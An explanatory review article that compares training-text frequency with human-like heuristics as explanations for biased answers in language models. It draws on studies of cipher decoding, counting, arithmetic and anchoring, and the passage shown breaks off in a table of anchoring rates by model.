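# Training-text frequency as an explanation of human-looking biases in language models

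## What is being explained: biased answers, heuristics and next-word prediction

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make some errors that look human. For example, a model's estimate can shift towards a number that appeared earlier in the question, or it can count 29 items as 30. One proposed explanation is training-text frequency. On this account, the wrong answer, or the usual version of the task, is common in the model's training text, and this makes the model more likely to produce the error when it predicts the next word. A rival explanation is that the model uses a shortcut much like a human one.

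### How a language model produces an answer

A language model handles text in tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes smaller pieces. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing applied to these systems, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) write this as P(xₜ | x₍<t₎), the probability of token x at position t given everything before it, including the user's question and whatever the model has already produced. In an example from *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a text begins "I wrote a", so "letter" and "book" should get high probabilities, and "waffle" and "the" low ones. To generate an answer, the program picks one token, either at random according to the probabilities or by always taking the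 most probable, adds it to the text and repeats.

Training usually has two phases. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and developers adjust its numerical parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. The target is always the token in the document, whether the text is true or false, exact or rounded. Because documents contain sums, summaries and translations, the model learns many tasks by predicting text, such as completing "17 + 34 =". In post-training, developers tune the resulting base model on smaller sets of instructions, human preferences or rewards so that it follows requests.

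Most models in public use have gone through both phases, which complicates any explanation based on pretraining alone. McCoy and colleagues analysed only next-word prediction because they conjectured that pretraining probably shapes a model more, since it is much the longer phase.

### Biases and heuristics

A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgement. Under the same conditions, the answers miss in the same direction instead of scattering as random errors would. A heuristic is a procedure that may produce such an error. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman argued that people replace the hard tasks of assessing probabilities and predicting values with a few simpler operations, which are generally useful but sometimes lead to severe errors.

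They compared this with judging distance by eye. The more sharply people see an object, the closer it appears. The rule is partly valid, because distant things do look less sharp, but in poor visibility it leads people to overestimate distances. A claim that someone or something uses a heuristic needs all three parts of this example: a cue (sharpness), a procedure that turns the cue into an estimate, and a circumstance in which the cue misleads.

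Anchoring is the tendency for estimates to stay too close to a starting value. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked participants whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than that number, then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they are given and adjust it too little.

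The conjunction fallacy is judging "A and B" more probable than B alone, which is an error because every case of "A and B" is also a case of B. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. The proposed cause is the representativeness heuristic. People judge how probable something is by how well it matches a type, and Linda's description fits a feminist bank teller better than a bank teller. The students may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist", so Tversky and Kahneman had another 119 people rate the probability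 of each statement on a nine-point scale, where that reading makes little sense. Of these, 82% still rated the conjunction higher.

In both articles, a pattern of errors is taken as evidence of a procedure in the mind. That inference is less secure for language models, because the training objective could also produce the same pattern. It therefore helps to define a model's bias without mentioning causes. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic, reproducible deviation from the correct answer in tasks where that answer can be computed. By this definition, a model can show an anchoring bias whether or not an anchoring heuristic causes it.

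The choice of test can also make a model look more human than it is. There are usually many ways to get a question wrong, and McCoy and colleagues point out that a test designed for people may bring out only the mistakes people tend to make. However, they did not test people on their own tasks, and they say that without such a comparison nobody can make strong claims about how far models differ from humans on those tasks.

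### What "common in the training text" can mean

Four quantities hide behind the phrase, and an argument that holds for one of them may fail for another.

| Quantity | What it measures | Two cases that differ in it |
|---|---|---|
| Token frequency | How often a single token occurs in text, whatever surrounds it | "the" and "waffle" |
| Output prior, P(output) | How probable a whole answer is as text, leaving the question aside | An ordinary sentence and the same words shuffled |
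| Input probability | How probable the text of the question is | A list of 29 letters and a list of 29 emojis |
| Task frequency | How often text illustrates a kind of task | Decoding a cipher with a shift of 13 and with a shift of 12 |

Token frequency is the simplest and explains the least. The standard example, given in the survey *Natural Language Processing* (2012), is that "the" occurs 69,971 times in the million-word Brown corpus of English, about 7% of its words. Yet "the" is very unlikely after "I wrote a". A model that just favoured frequent tokens would write nonsense, and nobody in this dispute claims that models work this way.

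The output prior is the probability of the whole answer, calculated by multiplying the probability of the first token by that of each later token given the ones before it. McCoy and colleagues built test sentences that show how much this can differ from token frequency. One sentence of medium probability is "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Its low-probability partner is "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Both have the same words and therefore the same token frequencies, but the second is far less probable as English. The difference between output prior and token frequency nearly disappears when the answer is one number, because a short number is often a single token. Counting tasks therefore make the two easy to confuse.

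The word "prior" can also be confusing because it has two meanings here. In one of the experiments that Tversky and Kahneman describe, participants read personality sketches and judged whether each person was an engineer or a lawyer. Their judgments were almost the same whether they had heard that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers or the reverse. They neglected a prior about the world, the share of engineers in the group. The output prior is how probable an answer is as a string of words, which can be high even when the answer is false. In explanations based on the output prior, the error comes from giving a prior too much weight.

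Input probability is how likely the text of the question is. Asking a model to count 29 emojis instead of 29 letters changes the input but not the task or the right answer. Often, input and output probability are harder to vary independently. In one task, McCoy and colleagues asked models to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it. The input and output share nearly all their words, so their probabilities rise and fall together, and the researchers could not separate the two effects in a single regression.

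Task frequency is how often a kind of problem appears in text, regardless of the particular question or answer. For example, a shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. People in online forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, but a shift of 12 has no such use. McCoy and colleagues estimate that the shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in internet text, though both procedures are equally simple. Encoding the same sentence both ways keeps the output prior fixed while changing the task frequency by a factor of over 100. The shift of 12 is a rare task variant, meaning a version of a familiar task that is about as complex but seldom appears in text.

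### How researchers measure it

The most direct source for estimating the output prior is the tested model. Where a developer gives access to next-token probabilities, researchers can see how probable the model makes each candidate answer, usually as a logarithm because the raw numbers get very small. These probabilities are weak evidence for a cause, because saying that a model assigns 30 a high probability only restates the fact that it outputs 30. They also reflect post-training and the question's wording, so they don't cleanly measure the output prior.

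A separate language model can be used to estimate how probable a text is. In *Embers of Autoregression*, the longer preprint of the same work, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used GPT-2, a much older and smaller OpenAI model, to score the sentences and words on which they tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To score a single word, they placed it in a neutral frame, *The word is "…"*, and took the probability that GPT-2 gave it there. This method yields a value for any string, including sentences that nobody has written. But GPT-2 is also a next-word predictor with its own quirks, and its training text differed from that of the models under test.

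Researchers can count how often a string or a task occurs in a body of text without using a model. Ideally they would use the text on which the tested model was trained, and for some open models they can. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares each Pythia model's log-probabilities with counts from The Pile, the public collection on which the models were trained. The counts cover runs of one to five words, since most longer passages occur once or never and a raw count could not rank them. Because the counts and the log-probabilities are measured separately, researchers can test how closely they agree.

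GPT-4's training text is not public, so McCoy and colleagues estimated how common each number is from C4, a large public collection of web text. They used the first million integers between 1 and 100 that appear in it. These include dates, prices and ages as well as answers to "how many?", so their frequencies are only a rough guide to how probable "30" is as the answer to a counting question.

Tasks are harder to count than numbers because text is not labeled with the tasks it illustrates. McCoy and colleagues searched C4 for phrases such as "rot13" and "Caesar cipher" and checked the hits by hand, discarding false ones such as a gene named ROT2. They did not require a page to contain an encoded message, so their result is a count of mentions. That count reflects task frequency only if people illustrate each shift roughly in proportion to how often they mention it and C4 resembles GPT-4's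 training text.

McCoy and colleagues could partly check how much depends on the choice of corpus by comparing counts for Pig Latin in two of them. Pig Latin is a children's word game with several versions, which differ in the syllable they add to words that begin with a vowel ("and" becomes "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay"). They found 32, 22, 12 and 9 instances of these versions, respectively, in C4, and 68, 46, 26 and 8 in The Pile. The order is the same in both, which is some evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the corpus, though the numbers are small.

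### One wrong count, three explanations

In an example from the preprint by McCoy and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters but also answered 30 when given 29. A single error like this might be a plain miscount. If the error recurs and the wrong answers tend to be numbers like 30, the model has a bias that needs explaining.

A person who glances at 29 letters and writes "30" is rounding. A model that gives the same answer may be doing something similar, replacing an uncertain count with a nearby round number. But 30 also occurs much more often in text than 29, and a system built to predict text may produce the more common number for that reason alone, without rounding. The example cannot distinguish between these explanations, since 30 is both the rounder number and the more common one. Roundness and frequency are also related, because people round when they write, which is probably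 part of why round numbers are so common in text.

On the frequency account, an apparent bias comes from the output prior, the input probability or the task frequency, and the model answers 30 because "30" is the more probable text. On the heuristic account, the model has learned a reusable shortcut, which is triggered by a cue in the question, such as a list too long to count reliably. On the imitation account, the model reproduces biased behaviour that its training text describes or displays, such as people writing "30" when they mean roughly 30. Huang and colleagues come close to this last account when they suggest that models may acquire the reasoning shortcuts embedded in human writing.

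## The frequency account: why common answers win even in deterministic tasks

McCoy and colleagues give the most developed version of the frequency account in *Embers of Autoregression*. They derived predictions from the training objective, next-word prediction (also called autoregression), and tested them on several models. The title refers to the traces they expected this objective to leave in tasks that look nothing like next-word prediction. Their central prediction concerns deterministic tasks, in which a fixed rule gives each question exactly one right answer. They predicted that performance would depend on how common that answer is as text, even though this should make no difference, and in nearly all of their tests it did.

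### Reasoning from the training task

McCoy and colleagues call their method teleological, after *telos*, the Greek word for goal. To predict how a system behaves, they argue, one should first ask what problem it developed to solve. They illustrate this with two birds. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds a year and have to find them again months later, while scrub jays rely much less on stored food. One would therefore expect nutcrackers to remember places better, and experiments found that they do.

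A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of internet text, so it learns the statistics of word sequences on the internet. This can cause difficulties when people use the model for something else. Similarly, some human back pain comes from walking upright with a body plan that evolved for four legs.

McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that the goal a model is trained for will not explain all of its properties, just as explanations by purpose can mislead in biology. They also say that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, so their results cannot show that next-word prediction specifically causes this sensitivity. This only slightly weakens the frequency account, which depends on what is common in the training text much more than on exactly how a model learns from it.

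### Why the prior matters when only one answer is right

The derivation treats the model's job as finding the most probable output for a given input. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, splits that quantity into parts:

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

The first factor on the right is the likelihood, which measures how well a candidate answer fits the question. The second is the output prior. P(input) is the same for every candidate, so the best answer is the one with the largest product of likelihood and prior.

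When many answers fit a question, the prior helps to choose among them. In a deterministic task only one answer fits, so the prior seems to have no role. For example, in the rot-13 cipher, which shifts each letter by 13 places, "bjy" decodes to "owl", while "own" would be encoded as "bja". The likelihood of "bjy" is therefore 1 given "owl" and 0 given "own". Since any prior multiplied by zero is zero, "own" cannot win however common it is.

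That is true of a perfect decoder. A neural network learns its estimates from examples, and McCoy and colleagues argue that these estimates are unlikely to be exact. If the network assigns "own" even a small likelihood, the product is no longer zero and the prior affects the result.

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from any experiment. Suppose the model's likelihood favours the right word, "owl", by 20 to 1, while the prior favours "own" by 50 to 1. To compare the two candidates, multiply the two ratios:

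P(owl | input) / P(own | input) = (20 / 1) × (1 / 50) = 0.4

The wrong word wins by 2.5 to 1, although the letters clearly favored the right one. If more practice with the cipher had raised the likelihood ratio to 1,000 to 1, the right word would win by 20 to 1 (1,000 / 50) against the same prior. The two words tie when the likelihood ratio is 50 to 1, the same size as the prior ratio.

Researchers often write this comparison in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of two answers' probabilities, because they can then add the contributions. In natural logarithms, the letters contribute +3.0 and the prior −3.9. The total of −0.9 favours the wrong word.

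How often the error appears also depends on how the program picks its words. If it sampled at random according to these probabilities, it would still write "owl" in two of every seven attempts. McCoy and colleagues ran their tests at a temperature of zero, a setting that makes the program always pick the most probable word, so a preference of 2.5 to 1 produces the error every time.

Even in a deterministic task, relying on the prior is statistically sound when a model has only noisy information about the letters, because most messages consist of ordinary words. McCoy and colleagues mention that the same tendency helps when correcting typing errors. On this analysis, the underlying weakness is the noisy likelihood, and the prior determines the direction of the resulting errors.

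The derivation predicts how a model should behave. In a footnote, McCoy and colleagues say they do not claim that models actually compute a likelihood and a prior, only that models should behave as if they did. Quite different internal mechanisms could produce that behavior, including ones that a psychologist might call shortcuts.

### Which frequencies should matter most

By the same reasoning, task frequency should matter routinely, because a model that has met few examples of a task has a noisier likelihood for it and so relies more on the prior. Input probability should matter less often. Models have had less practice with rare strings, but neural networks usually cope well with new inputs that resemble those they have seen. A model that can reverse a list of familiar words, for example, can probably reverse a list of unfamiliar ones. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected input probability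 to matter only when a task requires something that a model can learn only from that particular input.

The output prior, by contrast, affects the answer whenever the model is at all uncertain, and neural networks rarely give any answer a probability of exactly one. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that output probability would affect many more tasks than input probability.

### How the tests worked

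McCoy and colleagues gave 11 tasks to five models: Claude 3, Gemini 1.0, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In five of the tasks, they varied the probability of the answer directly: decoding a shift cipher, decoding Pig Latin, putting a reversed sentence back in order, swapping articles with the words before them, and forming acronyms from first letters. The other six were counting, sorting, multiplication, applying a linear function, a keyboard-based cipher, and recalling birthdays.

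The researchers chose hard tasks because they could not learn what makes errors more frequent from a model that made none. Most of the tasks also have a simple rule that works for any content. For example, moving each letter back 13 places decodes any rot-13 message, whether it is a news report or nonsense.

The tasks that used sentences had three probability levels, with 100 sentences in each. The high-probability sentences came from Global Voices, an online news service. For the medium level, the researchers used the language model RoBERTa to replace some words with others that were grammatical but unlikely in that position. Each replacement had the same number of letters and tokens as the original word. For the low level, they shuffled all but the first and last words of the medium-probability sentences. The models then had to recover each sentence from its encoded, reversed or otherwise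 altered form, so the correct answers ranged in probability from news sentences to shuffled words.

McCoy and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how several factors changed the chance of a right answer. These factors generally included the probabilities of the input and output, as estimated by GPT-2, and the lengths of both. Including length guards against mistaking an effect of longer answers for an effect of less probable ones.

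GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 process tokens instead of letters, but ignorance of spelling does not explain their failures on letter tasks. When McCoy and colleagues asked the models to spell 1,000 words that were each a single token, GPT-3.5 spelled 99.8% of them correctly and GPT-4 99.9%.

### What changed with the probability of the answer

GPT-4's accuracy was lower on all five tasks when the right answer was less probable.

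| Task | Accuracy with the most probable answers | Accuracy with the least probable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Putting a reversed sentence in order | 97% | 53% |
| Turning Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping articles with the words before them | 83% | 2% |
| Forming acronyms | 76% | 67% |

McCoy and colleagues found a statistically significant effect across the five models in every case but two. Gemini 1.0 decoded no cipher messages at any level, so there was nothing to compare, and Claude 3 showed no significant effect on acronyms.

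Some rows of the table are better evidence than others. Article swapping has the widest gap, but its input and output probabilities rise and fall together. Additional experiments suggested that output probability was the more likely cause. The cipher result separates the two more clearly, because the encoded messages were about equally improbable at all three levels. Still, a shuffled sentence also differs from a news sentence in grammar and sense, and these differences could matter in their own right.

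The acronym test avoids that problem. Every answer was a single word of seven letters and two tokens, such as the common "STOPPED" or the rare "GAMELIN", and all the words in the questions came from the most common group. With these controls, GPT-4's gap shrank to nine points but remained statistically significant. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 39% on common answers to 18% on rare ones.

Having a model work letter by letter raises its accuracy, but accuracy still depends on how probable the right answer is. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 decode seven-letter strings using chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 26% when the right answer was least probable (nonsense strings like "xcbrouw") to 70%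 when it was most probable (words like "mariner").

When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same problem with numbers in place of letters, it was almost always right, so it could evidently do the arithmetic that the cipher requires. With letters, its accuracy generally fell as each letter took more steps to decode. This suggests that some of the noise in the likelihood, whose source the derivation leaves open, comes from errors in individual steps. A longer procedure has more chances to go wrong, so it gives weaker evidence about the answer.

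Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the models combine memorisation with a noisy, probabilistic form of genuine reasoning. This gives frequency a narrower role than the earlier results might suggest, because the number of steps also affected accuracy. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that output probability still mattered for OpenAI's o1, whose cipher accuracy ranged from 47% to 92%.

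### Counting and common numbers

Of the 11 tasks, the counting results come closest to a familiar bias. McCoy and colleagues gave the models 30 lists of each length from 1 to 100 words and asked how many words each list contained. Accuracy often peaked at multiples of 10, which are the most frequent numbers in text.

Longer lists are harder to count, and larger numbers are generally rarer in text, so the researchers had to separate the effect of size from that of frequency. They first compared rank correlations, which measure how closely two orderings agree, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. GPT-4's accuracy had a correlation of 0.84 with the frequency of the right number and 0.70 with its size, ignoring the sign. For Claude 3, the figures were 0.85 and 0.66. Frequency was the better predictor for every model except Llama 3.

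McCoy and colleagues also ran a more direct test on the two GPT models. They picked numbers at least twice as common as their neighbours one or two places away, and compared accuracy on the two groups. The neighbours lie evenly on both sides, so both groups have the same average size. Accuracy was much higher for the common numbers. The models also did better on lists of 100 items than on many shorter lists whose lengths are rarer numbers, such as 59.

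A model's accuracy could peak at 30 even if it counts 30 items no better than 29. If it answers "30" whenever a list has roughly 30 items, it will be right for lists of 30 and wrong for lists of 29 or 31. A bias towards common answers would produce such peaks, and the errors would look like a rounding bias. But the numbers that are more common in text than their neighbours are probably mostly round, so the matched test rules out size as the explanation without separating the effects of roundness and frequency.

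### What the wrong answers look like

Accuracy figures show that improbable answers are harder for models to produce. The derivation also predicts which wrong answers models should give instead. This is a more demanding test, because many other sources of difficulty would lower accuracy without making any particular wrong answer more likely.

To test this, McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences and replaced one word in each with a grammatical but unlikely word at most two letter edits away. They encoded the new sentences in rot-13 and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode them. If the prior influences the answer, the models should restore the ordinary word. GPT-4 decoded "were chanted for security reasons" as "were changed for security reasons", "otters" as "others", "a very beige responsibility" as "a very big responsibility", and "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own". Both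 models produced the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one.

These near misses fit a likelihood that is good but not perfect. When a model has hardly learned a task, it has almost no evidence about the answer, so all candidates have about the same likelihood and the prior alone determines the answer. On the cipher task with a shift of 10, which is rare in text, GPT-4's answers were on average 68.4 letter edits away from the right ones, compared with 3.4 for rot-13. Many were well-known sayings or quotations. GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a university professor who had won awards in journalism and literature as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, and another as a version of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." Famous lines are highly probable as text, so the derivation accounts for these errors as well as the near misses.

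The output prior does not explain every error. When decoding some messages encoded with a shift of 2, GPT-4 wrote "decryption" instead of "decision", and "a code breaker" instead of "a city council". "Decryption" is much rarer than "decision", so the output prior would have favored the correct word. McCoy and colleagues attribute these errors to the instructions, which contained words like "cipher" and "decode". These made related words more likely in the answer, although they had no bearing on what the answer should be. A frequency account can explain this only if it includes how often words occur together, as well as the prior of the answer.

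### When the question's own frequency matters

Input probability had a much weaker effect, as predicted. When GPT-4 had to encode sentences in rot-13, its accuracy was 21% for high-probability sentences and 11% for low-probability ones. Input probability made no significant difference to GPT-4's accuracy on reversal, Pig Latin or acronyms. The results for counting were inconsistent. GPT-3.5 counted letters better than emojis, but GPT-4 did very slightly better with emojis.

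McCoy and colleagues also used rot-13 to compare the effects of improbable inputs and improbable outputs. Encoding and decoding are the same operation, because 13 is half of 26, but decoding turns improbable letters into ordinary English and encoding does the opposite. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly but encoded only 21%. Decoding would have been harder if improbable inputs had caused most of the difficulty. Reversal is also its own inverse, and GPT-4 scored 97% when the output was the normal sentence and 86% when it was the backwards one.

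Birthdays were the exception, as the theory had predicted, because no rule leads from a person's name to a date of birth. A model can give the date only if it learned it in training. McCoy and colleagues sorted public figures by how often their names appear in the C4 collection. GPT-4 gave the right date for 99% of the most-mentioned people and 23% of the least-mentioned. It was correct for the singer Carrie Underwood, for example, but gave 16 November 1960 for Jacques Hanegraaf, who was born on 14 December that year.

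Theoretical work supports this result. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) studied arbitrary facts, whose truth can't be worked out from the rest of the training text. They proved that, under their assumptions, a pretrained model with well-calibrated probabilities must state falsehoods about such facts at a rate close to the share of them that occur exactly once in training, even if the training text contains no errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives the same bound in a different way and applies it to birthdays: if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, base models should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. These results support the claim that rare facts cause errors, but because they concern only how often a model errs, they don't predict which wrong date it will give or whether its errors lean in one direction.

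Arithmetic is a harder case for the view that input probability rarely matters, because multiplication has a rule. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J-6B and two smaller GPT-Neo models, all trained on The Pile, and counted how often numbers occur in that dataset. They asked the models to multiply or add two numbers, the first below 100 and the second from 1 to 50, usually with a few solved examples in the prompt.

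The main measure, the performance gap, is the average accuracy on the most frequent tenth of the numbers minus that on the least frequent tenth. With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered 35.9% of the multiplication questions correctly, and the gap was 77.6 percentage points. Its accuracy on questions that began with 24 was more than 20 points higher than on those that began with 23. For addition, overall accuracy was 88.2% and the gap was 16.8 points. Even the least common of the numbers in the questions occur in The Pile on the order of millions of times.

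The gap in multiplication was even wider, at 89.9 points, when Razeghi and colleagues counted how often the first number appeared within a few words of the correct product. For 23 × 18, they would count passages in which 23 and 414 appear close together. This gap suggests the model was partly recalling products it had seen, but doesn't prove it, because the count includes passages where the two numbers appear together by chance.

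If frequency matters only where the model is uncertain, the gap should close once a model has mastered a task. This happened when GPT-J converted decades to years, which requires only adding a zero. With eight solved examples, its accuracy reached 99.6% and the gap fell from 38.8 points to zero. But the gap can also widen as overall accuracy improves. In conversions from months to weeks, increasing the number of solved examples from two to 16 raised accuracy from 30.1% to 84.5% but widened the gap from 8.5 to 43.4 points, so most of the improvement must have come on the more frequent items.

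Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and say that other factors may explain part of the correlation. Size and roundness are plausible candidates, because small numbers and multiples of 10 are common in text and also easier to multiply with the ordinary method. The study also measured only whether answers were right, not whether the wrong products tended to be common numbers, as a bias towards common answers would require.

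### From ciphers to biases

McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks and answers are harder for language models than others, but they explicitly do not claim that models cannot handle them. Most of their tests therefore used simple prompts, since a comparison needs the same conditions on both sides, not the best possible performance. They also expected models that can write and run code to do well on these tasks. A later model could decode a shuffled sentence correctly without refuting them, and a model that gets everything right provides no evidence either way. The percentages are weak evidence about current systems because the models tested date from 2023 and early 2024, several generations ago. Results varied even between versions of GPT-4, which seemed to do much better at reversal through its chat interface than through the API the researchers used.

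McCoy and colleagues ran no tests on people, so their results also do not show how far the errors are peculiar to machines. They suspect that people are less sensitive to these probabilities and can apply an abstract rule more evenly, but they expect one of their effects to occur in humans too. They cite Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), whose participants read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. McCoy and colleagues think that people decoding the sentence about the owl would probably write "own" as well. If so, an error can both follow the output prior and be human-like, and evidence that a model's errors track frequency does not show that people err for some other reason.

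None of the 11 tasks is a standard test of cognitive bias, so applying these findings to biases is an extension. The frequency account can explain a biased answer in the same way as "changed" or "own" if the model is uncertain about the right answer, the biased answer is more probable as text, and the errors tend towards it. Counting 29 items as 30 fits this pattern well. Anchoring does not fit so easily, because the estimate shifts with the number in the question. The output prior does not depend on the question, so it cannot explain the shift. The explanation would have to involve the number in the question, perhaps in the way that the word "cipher" led GPT-4 to write "decryption". A frequency account of anchoring therefore has to show which numbers tend to appear together in text, not just how common each answer is by itself.

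## The heuristic account: procedures triggered by a cue

Anchoring is the natural place to start with the heuristic account, because the output prior alone cannot explain it and the number in the question is an obvious cue for a learned shortcut. There is now good evidence that such cues shift models' answers, but much weaker evidence that a human-like procedure causes the shift.

### What would count as a heuristic

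Attributing an error to a heuristic is informative only if the claim predicts more than the error itself. One such prediction is that the error should change or disappear when researchers change or remove the cue and leave the rest of the question alone.

The error should also appear with new content. Tversky and Kahneman's question about African countries in the United Nations is so well known that training data probably includes descriptions of it. A model that anchors only on that question may be reproducing the reported result.

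Finally, the error should vary with the same conditions as in people. Human anchoring is strongest under uncertainty, so a model that anchored just as strongly when its confidence in the answer was high would not be behaving like a person. Human anchoring also persists despite awareness, expertise and incentives for accuracy, according to the psychological literature cited in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026).

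Early studies mostly looked for similarities between models' written answers and people's. Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using Cognitive Psychology to Understand GPT-3*, tested an early OpenAI model on tasks from cognitive psychology. According to Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, they found human-like patterns in several tasks, along with limited reasoning and sensitivity to experimental conditions. That sensitivity fits poorly with the heuristic account, because a heuristic should respond to its cue, and an effect that depends on incidental details looks less like a reusable procedure.

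### Why a fixed prior cannot produce the shift

The main argument against explaining anchoring by the output prior needs only a little algebra. Ask a model the same question twice, once with a low anchor and once with a high one, and compare the log-odds of the same two answers, a and b. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds with the high anchor are:

log [P(a | high) / P(b | high)] = log [P(high | a) / P(high | b)] + log [P(a) / P(b)]

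Here "high" stands for the whole question with the high anchor in it. The line for the low anchor is the same except that "low" replaces "high". Subtracting it gives the shift:

shift = log [P(high | a) / P(high | b)] − log [P(low | a) / P(low | b)]

The prior term, log [P(a) / P(b)], is the same in both lines, so it cancels. A model may well tend to answer 50 whatever the question, but that tendency is the same with both anchors. Only the likelihood terms remain, and since the questions differ only in the anchor, the shift must come from something that depends on the cue.

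Task frequency and input probability don't explain much of the anchoring effect either. Task frequency is constant because the task is the same in both versions. Input probability can differ, since one anchor may be a rarer number than the other, and a rarer question might leave the model with a noisier likelihood, so that it relies more on the prior. But this would pull its answers towards common numbers, and there is no reason that should produce higher answers after high anchors and lower ones after low anchors.

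The argument rules out only a fixed preference for certain answers. Training text could still link the numbers in questions to similar numbers in answers, and the argument doesn't show what kind of process uses the cue.

### Shifts in the probabilities themselves

Valencia-Clavijo's experiment closely matches this design. It covers six small open models: Llama-2-7B, Phi-2, Gemma-2B, Falcon-RW-1B, GPT-Neo-125M and GPT-2. One prompt repeats Tversky and Kahneman's question about African countries, including the wheel and the anchors of 10 and 65. Because the models may have seen this question in training, Valencia-Clavijo used it only as a control and left it out of the overall results.

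The main results come from five other questions, about the share of UN members that are Asian, South American, English-speaking, French-speaking or in the European Union. Each question appeared with two pairs of anchors, one of 10 and 65 and another also 55 points apart, such as 30 and 85. With six models, this gives 60 comparisons between a low and a high anchor.

Valencia-Clavijo calculated the log-probability that each model gave to every answer from "0%" to "100%", rescaled the probabilities to add up to one, and used them to compute a weighted average answer. The models did not write answers themselves. Because the 101 candidates are the same under both anchors, any fixed preference among them cancels when the two averages are compared.

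The average was higher with the high anchor in 58 of the 60 comparisons, and both exceptions came from Llama-2-7B. The shift ranged from 11.6 to 35.7 percentage points in Gemma-2B and from 1.5 to 12.1 points in Phi-2. Across the six models, the median shift with anchors of 10 and 65 was 7.2 points, compared with 20 points in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. That comparison is loose because the human figure comes from a single question, which the models were not asked.

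The consistent direction is better evidence than the significance tests. Those tests treat the 101 log-probabilities as separate observations, but they all come from the same model and prompt, so Valencia-Clavijo uses the p-values only as diagnostics.

Valencia-Clavijo also tried to measure how much the anchor contributed by running all 16 combinations of the prompt's four parts: the scene, the comparison, the request for an estimate, and the anchor number. For each answer, the anchor's contribution is the change in log-probability when the anchor is added, averaged over the combinations of the other three parts. This average is called a Banzhaf value, after a measure of voting power.

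The Banzhaf values were less consistent than the shifts. In GPT-Neo-125M, the high anchor raised the estimate in all ten comparisons but had a lower Banzhaf value than the low anchor in eight of them. Both findings can hold because the reported value is an average over all 101 answers, so it measures whether the anchor made percentages in general more probable. An anchor could favour the answers near it and still have a low average.

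These results satisfy the first requirement, dependence on the cue, and partly satisfy the second, since the effect carried over to new questions and new pairs of numbers. However, all the questions concern percentages of UN members. Each anchor also appears twice in the prompt, once as the random number and once in the comparison. People might reasonably take a number in a comparison as a hint, so it matters whether an irrelevant number has the same effect.

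### Comparison questions and irrelevant numbers

Larger models seem to distinguish between the two kinds of anchor. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 100 questions, which they generated with DeepSeek-R1 and then filtered and checked by hand. In 60 of the questions, the model had to make a comparison before giving an estimate, such as saying whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords and then estimating the number. The other 40 began with an irrelevant statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114", and then asked for an estimate, such as the weight of a pelican.

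For the comparison questions, the researchers used the anchoring index, a standard measure in psychology that divides the difference between the median estimates under the high and low anchors by the difference between the anchors. An index of 0 means that the anchor had no effect, and 1 means that the estimates differed by as much as the anchors. Tversky and Kahneman's participants had an index of 0.36 (20 divided by 55), and Huang, Bie and colleagues put the usual human range at 0.4 to 0.6. They counted a question as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4. For irrelevant numbers, they required a significant difference and an average change of more than 20% from the answer given without the number.

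| Model | Anchored by a comparison | Anchored by an irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50.0% | 61.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% | 5.0% |

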